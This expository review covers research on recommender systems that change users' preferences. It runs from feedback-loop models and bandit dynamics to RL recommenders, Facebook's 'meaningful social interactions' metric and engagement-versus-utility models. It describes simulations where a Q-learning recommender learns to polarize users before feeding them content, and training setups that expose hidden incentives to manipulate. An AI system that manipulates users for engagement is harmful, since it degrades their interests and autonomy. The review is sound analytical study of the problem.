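An earlier paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), models the user's interest separately from the system's estimate of it. Interest in item *a* at time *t* is a number μₜ(*a*), which can change each time the system shows the item, and μₜ is the list of these numbers for all items. Interest is weakly degenerate when its distance from the starting point, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it repeatedly falls back. It is strongly degenerate when the distance tends to infinity, which means that it eventually stays above any given limit.

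Their theorems concern an item that the system shows infinitely often. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Even a person whose interest nearly always returns to the middle can meet this requirement, because in infinite time even very unlikely runs away from the middle happen. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single step exceeds a fixed size and that, once interest is far enough from the middle, it moves further out by at least a fixed amount on average.

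To compare policies, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. The user clicks an item with probability σ(μ). A click changes interest in the item by δ and a missing click changes it by −δ, where each item has its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01. They tested five policies:

- The "optimal oracle" shows the items with the highest δ, whose clicks raise interest the most.
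- The "oracle" knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the top five.
- Thompson sampling, a bandit method, draws a plausible click rate for each item from what it has seen so far and shows the highest.
- UCB, another bandit method, adds a bonus to items it has rarely shown and tries every new item first.
- The random policy ignores the user.

Users' interests drifted from their starting point under all five policies. They drifted fastest by far under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and the random policy. Perfect knowledge of current interests therefore led to faster drift than the bandits' imperfect estimates did.

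For about half of the items in this simulation, δ is negative, so a click lowers interest, as it might for a song people soon tire of. Interest in these items drifts back towards zero, so the paper is wrong to say that interest in every item tends to infinity, and the strong theorem does not apply to them. Policies that optimize for clicks or growth end up recommending mostly items from the other half.

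Some remedies had unexpected effects. Adding a little noise to the oracle's choices sped up degeneration, because it led the system to items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it had been showing. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration. Enlarging the catalogue slowed it for the bandits and the random policy but sped it up for both oracles, which had more items with fast-growing appeal to find. The best remedy found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate or faster, since a system can then limit how often it shows any one item. With steady growth, Thompson sampling stopped degenerating within the 10,000 steps of that test, but the two oracles did not.

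Whether adding new items helps depends on what people become attached to. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, and video platforms rarely add categories, even though they get new videos every second. They also assume that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another. Kalimeris and colleagues object that this contradicts the premise of collaborative filtering. In their model, a new video takes on the scores of the videos it resembles, so new uploads don't help.

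### From a random path to a differential equation

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, asked whether a system that wrongly assumes fixed tastes can still learn them. Their recommender, a linear bandit, assumes that the average reward from an item with attributes *w* is *w · ψ*, where *ψ* is a fixed list of the user's preferences. After every response, it refits its estimate *θ* of *ψ* to the whole history by least squares. It then shows each item with probability proportional to *e*^(*a w · θ*). The larger *a* is, the more the system favors items it already rates highly (exploitation) over trying others (exploration).

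The real *ψ* is not fixed. Each recommendation pulls it towards the item shown:

*ψ*(*t*+1) = *ψ*(*t*) + β(*t*) (*w* − *ψ*(*t*))

Both *θ* and *ψ* follow random paths and affect each other, so they are hard to analyse directly. Stochastic approximation solves this problem. The technique can be illustrated with a hypothetical feed that has just two kinds of video, *w* = +1 and *w* = −1, so that taste *ψ* is a single number between −1 and 1.

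The method treats each update as a small step in an average direction plus noise that averages to zero. The steps in the estimate shrink like 1/(*t*+1) because each new response is a smaller share of the history. The steps in the user's preferences must shrink at a matching rate, so Lankireddy and colleagues assume that (*t*+1)β(*t*) settles at a constant ρ. They justify this with research suggesting that early experiences shape preferences most.

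The next step is to drop the noise and keep the average direction. This is legitimate because the step sizes add up to infinity, so the process can travel any distance, while their squares add up to a finite number, so the accumulated noise eventually stops mattering.

We can treat the steps as continuous time τ, the sum of the step sizes so far. This time grows like the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so τ increases by 1 each time that number multiplies by about 2.7. For someone who has had 1,000 recommendations, τ increases by 1 by the time they reach about 2,700.

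 For the two-video feed, the resulting equations are

d*θ*/dτ = *ψ* − *θ*

d*ψ*/dτ = ρ (tanh(*aθ*) − *ψ*)

The estimate chases the taste, and the taste chases the average recommendation, which is tanh(*aθ*).

The random path can settle only at points where both rates are zero, which requires *θ* = *ψ* and *ψ* = tanh(*aψ*).

| *a* | Where taste settles | Share of the favoured video |
|---|---|---|
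| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.66 or −0.66 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.96 or −0.96 | 98% |

When *a* is at most 1, everyone ends up neutral, whatever they liked at first. Above 1, people end up on one side or the other, depending partly on their early tastes. Lankireddy and colleagues prove more generally that there is a single resting point if *a* is below 2/‖*W*‖², where ‖*W*‖ measures the size of the table of item attributes. They also prove that as *a* grows without limit, the resting points approach those of a system that shows only its top-rated items. The bound is exactly 1 for the two-video feed, but it can be well below the value of *a* at which users separate. In one of their three-item examples the bound is also 1, yet simulated users with different starting tastes ended at the same point when *a* was 7 and separated only when it was 8.

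They also state that every resting point is stable, meaning that a user near it will return to it. The two-video feed is a counterexample. At *a* = 2, neutrality is still a resting point, but the slightest lean to one side grows. The proof omits how a change in the estimate affects what the system recommends next. Correcting this error strengthens the case for polarization, because it rules out users staying in the middle under heavy exploitation.

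At every resting point *θ* equals *ψ*, so the system's predictions are right on average. An engineer checking accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the system helped produce the tastes it now predicts.

With many users, the system describes each person by a list of attributes and learns one shared set of numbers. Lankireddy and colleagues give two conditions under which it can still match everyone's preferences. The first requires as many independent attributes as users, which is impractical for a large platform. The second is a geometric condition that designers can meet by adding the constant 1 to every list. It works for any number of users, but one way to satisfy it is for everybody to have the same taste. In a simulation of 100 people, about 70 came to prefer the same item when their attributes were random, compared with all 100 when the attributes met the geometric condition.

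Infrequent users are at particular risk of adopting someone else's tastes. In one simulation, two people had nearly identical attributes. When one made only 2% of the visits, the system gave both similar recommendations and their tastes converged. When each made 49% of the visits, the system could tell them apart, and they ended up with different tastes.

### The answer depends on the psychology

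In the bandit model, people come to like whatever they see. Psychologists call this growing preference for familiar things the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei et al., 2022) turns this and two other classic effects into user models. The other two are operant conditioning, in which rewarding experiences strengthen a behaviour and unrewarding ones weaken it, and hedonic adaptation, in which people's feelings return towards a baseline after a change.

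Whether a model assumes mere exposure or conditioning can reverse the advice to a designer. If a feed shows someone more of what they dislike in order to broaden their interests, the dislike fades under mere exposure, but each bad experience can deepen it under conditioning. Jiang's model is closer to conditioning, since ignoring an item usually lowers its appeal if clicking it would have raised it. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022) that is also closer to conditioning, in which people move towards content that fits their beliefs and reject content that does not.

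Adaptation can remove the polarization altogether. If a fraction *h* of the pull on taste in the two-video feed comes from a neutral baseline and the rest from recommendations, taste settles where *ψ* = (1 − *h*) tanh(*aψ*). With the same recommender and *a* = 2, taste settles at ±0.96 when *h* = 0, at ±0.57 when *h* = 0.3, and at zero when *h* = 0.6.

People can also decline recommendations. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024), a simulation framework, includes both users' resistance to the algorithm and their inertia in relying on its suggestions. How much resistance protects someone depends on what they do instead. If the user of the two-video feed ignores half of the recommendations and chooses by current taste, those choices don't change taste on average, so drift takes longer but ends in the same place. If the user falls back on fixed habits, those habits act like the baseline above and can prevent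 polarization. A trial of a few weeks might find equally slow drift in both cases.

This uncertainty matters for policies meant to reduce harm. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues look for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content, accounting for how recommendations change the user. They optimize for the point where the user's profile has settled. To calculate that point, a platform must know which items are harmful, how strongly they attract each user and how recommendations change the user's interests.

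An error in the last of these can make an unsafe setting look safe. If the operator of the two-video feed believes that *h* is 0.6, any *a* up to 2.5 looks safe, and *a* = 2 leaves a margin. But if there is actually no pull to a baseline, *a* = 2 takes users to 0.96. Facebook's rule of cutting scores for people above 25% exposure avoids this error because it needs only a classifier and a log of what people saw, but it does not establish how much demotion is enough.

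### Evidence that tastes change

Most data from working platforms are about what people consume. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that the films MovieLens recommended, and the films its users engaged with, became less diverse over time. Jiang and colleagues tried to fit their own models to MovieLens data, but the results were inconclusive and depended on what they used as a proxy for interest. Falling diversity is also weak evidence of drift, because Aridor's simulated users narrowed their consumption even without a recommender.

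Some experiments have measured preferences more directly. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) studied how the ratings a recommender displays affect people's preferences when they consume an item. This could be an anchoring effect that fades within the hour, and it comes more from the displayed number than from repeated exposure. Porcaro and colleagues (2024) tracked people's listening and their attitudes to electronic music over several weeks of recommendations from the genre. Participants became more open to it. This is closer to preference drift and shows that recommended music can change attitudes, but it doesn't show that a commercial feed does, because the researchers chose the recommendations for the study.

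In Holtz's trial on Spotify, a deployed system, personalized podcast recommendations seem to have changed what people streamed elsewhere in the app. New tastes would explain this result, but so would other parts of the app adjusting their recommendations in response to the extra streams. A direct test of whether tastes changed would randomly assign people to different feeds for months, then offer everyone the same items in the same order, record their choices and ask for ratings. None of the platform studies described here did this.

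## Recommenders that plan ahead and shift preferences

Lankireddy's bandit recommends what it predicts people will like now, and changes their tastes only as a side effect. Reinforcement learning also rewards later clicks, so a recommender trained this way can increase its reward by making its users easier to please.

### A click now against more clicks later

Suppose a service shows two videos in a row to a viewer who clicks on 40% of cooking videos and 20% of crime videos. One crime video raises the viewer's click rate on crime videos to 70%.

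| Plan | Expected clicks, first video | Expected clicks, second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cooking, crime | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Crime, cooking | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Crime, crime | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A one-step recommender compares 0.4 for cooking with 0.2 for crime, shows a cooking video, and then makes the same comparison again. It would do this even if its engineers gave it an exact model of how crime videos change the viewer, because the quantity it maximizes doesn't include that effect. A recommender that maximizes the two-step total shows a crime video both times.

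Most systems that plan use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Here, the system chooses crime over cooking if 0.2 + 0.7γ is greater than 0.4 + 0.4γ, which is true when γ is above two thirds. Setting γ to 0 gives the one-step system, which researchers call myopic. The early loss matters less in longer sequences. Over ten videos without discounting, crime gets 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5 clicks and cooking gets 4.

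The total does not measure whether the viewer is better off. If we replace crime with chess, the same numbers apply to a service that introduces someone to a lasting hobby.

Stuart Russell popularized a version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called the claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it. The claim needs two corrections as a statement about incentives. A system that maximizes only the next click has no incentive to change preferences, and making users more predictable does not by itself increase clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable.

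### The path through the user

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally define "user tampering", a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and different shapes mark the system's decisions, facts about the world, and rewards.

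Their diagram has a recommendation *A*, a reward *R* and a state *S*, which is the platform's record of recent recommendations and responses. It also needs a variable that the platform cannot see. Suppose that Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The platform's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's hidden interests, θ, with one arrow from the recommendation to the user's later interests and another from those interests to later clicks. Two paths now lead from the first recommendation to a reward:

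*A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₁

*A*₁ → θ₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂

On the upper path, the user clicks on the recommended item, as the designers intended. On the lower path, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which then affect the response to the next item. The system may have an incentive to control any variable on a path from a decision to a reward. The lower path ends only at the second reward, so the one-step recommender lacks the incentive to control the user's interests.

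The diagram relies only on the assumptions that recommendations can affect interests and that interests affect clicks, so it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether a learner will find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" when the path exists and influencing the user along it would raise the expected reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in some state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

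They also considered existing remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, but most would not work here. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the user is part of the environment. Several remedies require that the hidden quantity, here the user's interests, leave no trace in the system's records, but clicks are such a trace, and the recommender cannot learn without them. Another remedy would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's interests, so that changing the actual user brings no reward. That model would have to keep up with people whose interests change on their own. Otherwise someone who becomes interested in politics without the recommender's influence would keep getting the feed of a person with no interest in it.

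### A recommender that polarizes first

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender offers 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A simulated user consists of three click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
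| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor with a mean above 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists' preferences do not change. The rule is a crude model of experimental findings by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

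This rule can reward showing right-wing articles to the strong-left user. Showing only left-wing articles earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If each right-wing article raises the left-wing click rate by 10%, showing seven first brings that rate to its limit of 0.75, and the total becomes 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks. Even a single right-wing article increases the total if it raises the rate by more than about 2.6%.

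The recommender had to learn this from clicks. It used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. The state was a count of recommendations and clicks for each source, the reward was one point per click, and γ was 0.999. Each training episode began with one of the five users, chosen at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the learned policy 10,000 times on each user.

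For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, despite the low click rate. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped, and centrists got a feed that matched their initial tastes. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training set, such as one who started at 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others.

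Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern without training the comparison recommender their definition requires. The inference is still sound, because nothing else would explain why a system that has identified a user as left-wing spends a quarter of the episode on articles that user mostly ignores. Their reason for using simple Q-learning is weaker. They cite its provable convergence to the best policy, but that guarantee applies when the state contains everything relevant to the future, and these counts do not record whether the left-wing clicks came before or after the right-wing articles.

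Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommends at random for ten steps and then stays with whichever source has received the most clicks per article. It received a similar reward, which suggests that deliberate tampering gained little in this environment. They find the result more worrying for this reason, since retraining kept producing the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done about as well. The crude policy still causes some polarization, because about a third of its random articles come from the side the user opposes.

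### Incentives that the training procedure exposes

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the problem may remain even when γ is set to 0. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own incoming data. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

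An incentive for a behaviour is called "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained. A one-step recommender's incentive to change its users is present but hidden. Engineers who don't know the incentive is being hidden may expose it by changing the training method.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

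| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by half a point at the current step but lowers it by a full point at the next. Cooperating, like showing the crime video, therefore gives up some reward now for a better position later. A learner with γ = 0 should defect every time, and ordinary one-step learners almost always did.

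The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Each learner still looked only one step ahead, but those that happened to cooperate had higher rewards at copying time, so cooperation spread. Large populations and short intervals often led to widespread cooperation.

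Learners could come to cooperate even when the procedure copied them after every step, so that selection used only one reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have the better reward. In a separate test, Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population also learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave it a particular starting memory and state. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

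Companies do something similar by hand when they run several one-step rankers side by side for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. Each ranker's early recommendations can affect how its users engage later in the month, so the comparison can favour a ranker that shifts its users' preferences. The experiments do not cover this case.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article raises that reader type's interest in the topic, and reader types who like what they see visit more often. The researchers compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based selection for accuracy, over 20 trials. Selection made predictions accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. It increased the shift only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%; less accurate ones caused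 less shift with selection than without it. The researchers say that shift occurs in this environment "by construction", so the experiment tests how much selection adds to it.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later gain from a learner's short-term loss goes to another learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings. In the news service, it did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable there because the copies develop different readerships, and a recommendation that suits one readership may not suit another.

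### Predicting a shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed addressing the incentive directly by forecasting how a policy would change people's preferences and penalizing the policy for that change. Their method has four steps.

1. Learn how preferences change. A neural network reads a user's past lists of recommendations and choices and estimates the user's next preferences. Nobody can observe those, so the training also assumes a choice model, the rule by which users pick from a list. The network learns to output preferences that, under this rule, make the recorded choices likely.
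2. Simulate the new policy. The policy produces a list, the network predicts a choice, and the program adds both to the history and repeats. Many such runs give a forecast of preferences under a policy that no real user has yet met.
3. Compare the forecast with shifts that the designers trust. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the same user would develop with a random recommender, which the researchers call natural preference shifts.
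4. Train the policy on three scores with equal weight: how well the chosen items suit the user's current preferences, how well they would have suited the initial ones, and how well they would have suited the natural ones.

To test the method, Carroll and colleagues represented tastes and items as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. Users' tastes started around 130° and moved towards tastes that users expected the coming feed to satisfy, based on the current feed. Users with tastes near 270° chose less randomly than others and so produced more engagement, which meant a planning recommender could increase engagement by moving users there. With a random recommender, users tended to drift towards 80° instead.

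Suppose a system has shifted someone's tastes from 130° to 270° and now recommends an item at 270°. The item scores 1 on their current tastes, −0.77 on their initial tastes and, if their natural taste is 80°, −0.98 on their natural taste. A system that tracks only engagement would rate the recommendation as perfect, but the three scores sum to −0.75.

The researchers first gave the recommenders an exact model of how the simulated users change. The table shows average totals per user, and the small discrepancies in the last column come from rounding.

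| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (γ = 0) | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon (γ = 0.99) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% and produced choices that were worthless by the standard of users' original tastes. The penalty reversed this but lowered engagement by 30% in this table. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few companies would accept it. Oddly, the items in the last row suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the system was serving tastes that had since changed.

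Next, the researchers replaced exact knowledge with a network trained on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices each. The penalty still worked. Policies trained on the network's simulated users had true sums of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the network estimated the sum without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice its true value. It ranked the policies correctly but understated how far the unpenalized one would shift people's preferences, possibly because the recorded sequences came from largely random recommendations and contained little sustained steering.

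### What the remedy has to assume

The penalty depends on the accuracy of its user model, including the choice model, which describes how users choose. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong assumption about how randomly users choose, it still estimated preferences nearly as well as exact inference did, though larger errors made its estimates worse. They also found that a wrong choice model predicted users' choices less well, and suggest that a platform could detect the error this way.

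Some errors in a user model can't be detected from recorded choices. In a common choice model, a person picks politics over sport with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more they like politics and β is how consistently they act on their tastes. If someone picks politics 73% of the time in January and 88% in June, β*d* has risen from 1 to 2. Their preference for politics (*d*) may have doubled, or their tastes may be the same and β may have doubled because they have become quicker at finding what they want. Both explanations fit the recorded choices equally well, but the person's taste has changed only in the first. A platform that assumes the wrong one will therefore either penalize a harmless policy or approve a harmful one.

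The baselines involve assumptions too. A random recommender is hardly a natural condition, because if people come to like what they see, it draws them towards whatever fills the catalogue. On a platform full of celebrity gossip, for example, it would make users fond of gossip. In Lankireddy's model, a random feed with equal numbers of two opposite kinds of video makes everyone neutral, so this part of the penalty would apply to any lasting enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless policies.

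Even with a perfect user model, designers would still have to decide how much a person's earlier and later preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose standards change, so that the same person can score the same outcome differently at different times. It compares eight natural definitions of the system's objective, each of which may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. The penalty gives equal weight to initial, natural and current tastes, which is a compromise between such definitions.

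### Planning recommenders in use

Companies use reinforcement learning in recommenders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that working deployments confine it to a narrow part of the decision and keep the surrounding ranker or controller. Companies also train these recommenders mostly on logged data. For example, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that cannot experiment on users and learns only from sequences that an earlier policy produced.

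Training a policy on another policy's records requires weighting each record. If the new policy would show an item twice as often as the old one did, the record of that item counts double. These weights multiply over a sequence, so ten such items give a weight of 1,024, and a few rare sequences can dominate the training. Engineers therefore cap the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a live metric worsened by 0.5% when YouTube loosened its cap.

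This way of training makes elaborate manipulation harder to learn. If the old policy showed a left-wing reader right-wing articles 5% of the time, independently at each step, fewer than one sequence in a billion would start with seven of them in a row. A learner might still piece the strategy together from shorter stretches.

The planning horizon is also often short. *RecoMind* (2025) optimizes engagement within a session (one continuous period of use) and keeps its policy close to the existing production model's, partly for safety. A trial on a video streaming platform produced significant gains in engagement. This objective doesn't reward a system for cultivating a taste that would increase engagement only next month, though it could still reward changing someone's mood or interests for the next half hour.

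*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese company Kuaishou that optimizes the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a trial on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. It also ran from July to October 2024 on the live-streaming feed of Kuaishou's app Kwai, where viewers can send paid gifts to streamers. There it served 20% of users, more than 20 million people, and revenue rose by 38.64% relative to the other users. The extra revenue could come from better matches between viewers and streamers, or from viewers growing more attached to streamers than they otherwise would have, and these figures do not separate the two.

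Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) has a similar limit. Its method credits recommendations for later engagement, and the paper tests it on Pinterest's home feed with measures such as time spent, saves and the number of daily, weekly and monthly users. All of these would rise whether the system served existing tastes better or made tastes easier to serve.

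Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a deployed recommender has learned to shift preferences in order to earn more engagement later. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and evaluations of the deployments above measure engagement, retention and revenue. Outsiders can check very little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes companies' public documentation as minimal and draws partly on leaked Facebook documents. A company could search its own logs for the pattern seen in the political simulation. It would check whether the planning system shows certain users items with low predicted engagement more often than a one-step ranker would, and whether those users then become more profitable.

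Sceptics have a good case that the danger is still hypothetical. In all three simulations, the researchers built in the effect that the recommender then exploited, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive. Real tastes may be harder to move, or may move in ways that a system cannot predict from clicks. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) point out in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that the evidence is mixed even for the related and much more studied claims about filter bubbles and rabbit holes, partly because almost every study defines these terms differently.

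The simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find such an effect when it exists, even when no one intended it. How much that matters in practice depends on how far recommendations can change real tastes over the period a system plans for, which the published trials did not measure. Avoiding long-horizon training would remove one incentive to shift preferences but would not stop the drift, since the one-step recommender in the circle simulation also moved users towards 270°, though less strongly.

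## Engagement taken for satisfaction at Facebook and Twitter

A recommender can serve its users badly even without changing their tastes, if its designers treat what people do on the platform as a measure of what they value. Designers are strongly tempted to do this because platforms record engagement constantly but almost never observe utility. In 2018 Facebook tried to avoid this problem by rewarding a more sociable kind of engagement.

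### Facebook's points for conversation

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and relatives, and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. He cited research suggesting that keeping in touch with people is better for well-being than passive reading and watching. Staff called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

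Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the formula in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected. Substantial comments earned the same thirty points even when the commenters were arguing with each other.

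According to the documents, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had adapted to the change. Staff at one Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of their total, and they blamed the algorithm.

Facebook made several corrections. In 2020 it removed a boost for posts likely to be reshared down long chains, but only for health and civic topics. According to notes from a meeting that April, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), Facebook's engagement metric. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook cut the weight of the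 angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

The documents establish the weights, the warnings and the corrections. They are weaker evidence of how much the change altered politics, since the political parties were describing their own behaviour and had other reasons to become more negative. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before it existed. Its motive is also disputed. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook was worried about falling engagement when it made the change. Frances Haugen, the former employee who copied the documents, accused the company of putting profit before safety, which it denied.

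### A session under shared control

A platform can mistake engagement for satisfaction even when it means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that only wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

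Their user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, the session continues or ends as follows:

- With probability *p*, the item appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- Otherwise system 2 decides. It stays if it is still interested and leaves if it is not.

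System 2 stays interested after each item with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* on average until System 2 loses interest, and nothing for the rest of the session. Consuming any item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness and *q* its span.

The session therefore has two phases. Let *N* be the expected number of items before system 2 is done. There is always a first item, and with probability *q* the situation then repeats, so *N* = 1 + *qN*, which gives *N* = 1/(1 − *q*). Let *M* be the expected number of further items that system 1 consumes after that. With probability *p* there is one more item and the situation repeats, so *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each item in the first phase yields *v* − *W* on average, and each item in the second loses *W*. Expected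 time *T*, counted in items, and expected utility *S* are therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It can foresee what system 1 will do, so it stays away if *S* is negative.

In one example, a video feed has *q* = 0.8, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1. The platform starts to favour videos that end on a cliffhanger, which raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The average session grows 24%, from 5.25 items to 6.5, but utility falls 56%, from 2.25 to 1. The table compares this case with one where moreish videos are also better, with *v* = 1.5 + 0.8*p*.

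| Moreishness *p* | Expected items per visit | Utility, value fixed | Utility, value rising with *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 | 2.97 |
| 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 (stays away) | 1.7 |

When value is fixed, sessions lengthen as *p* rises to 0.714, where they average 7.5 items and utility is zero. Above that point, the user quits the platform. The platform would see engagement rise for months, and then one of its heaviest users would abruptly leave.

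Some of these conclusions hold for every setting of the parameters. Raising *p* alone always lengthens sessions and lowers utility until the user stops visiting, so among feeds that differ only in moreishness, the most engaging one that people still visit gives them no utility. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the most engaging content gives users less utility than they could have had, it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case can happen to someone with perfect self-control, for example when a series of long tutorials replaces one short video that would have answered the question.

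Whether more engagement means more utility depends on what content is available. In the last column, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 would increase both time and utility, and raising it further would increase only time. Utility rises at first only if value increases by more than *W*(1 − *q*) per unit of moreishness, or 0.2 here. The paper's proposition states that some moreishness is always best when value rises with moreishness, but the formula in its proof gives an optimum of zero for smaller slopes.

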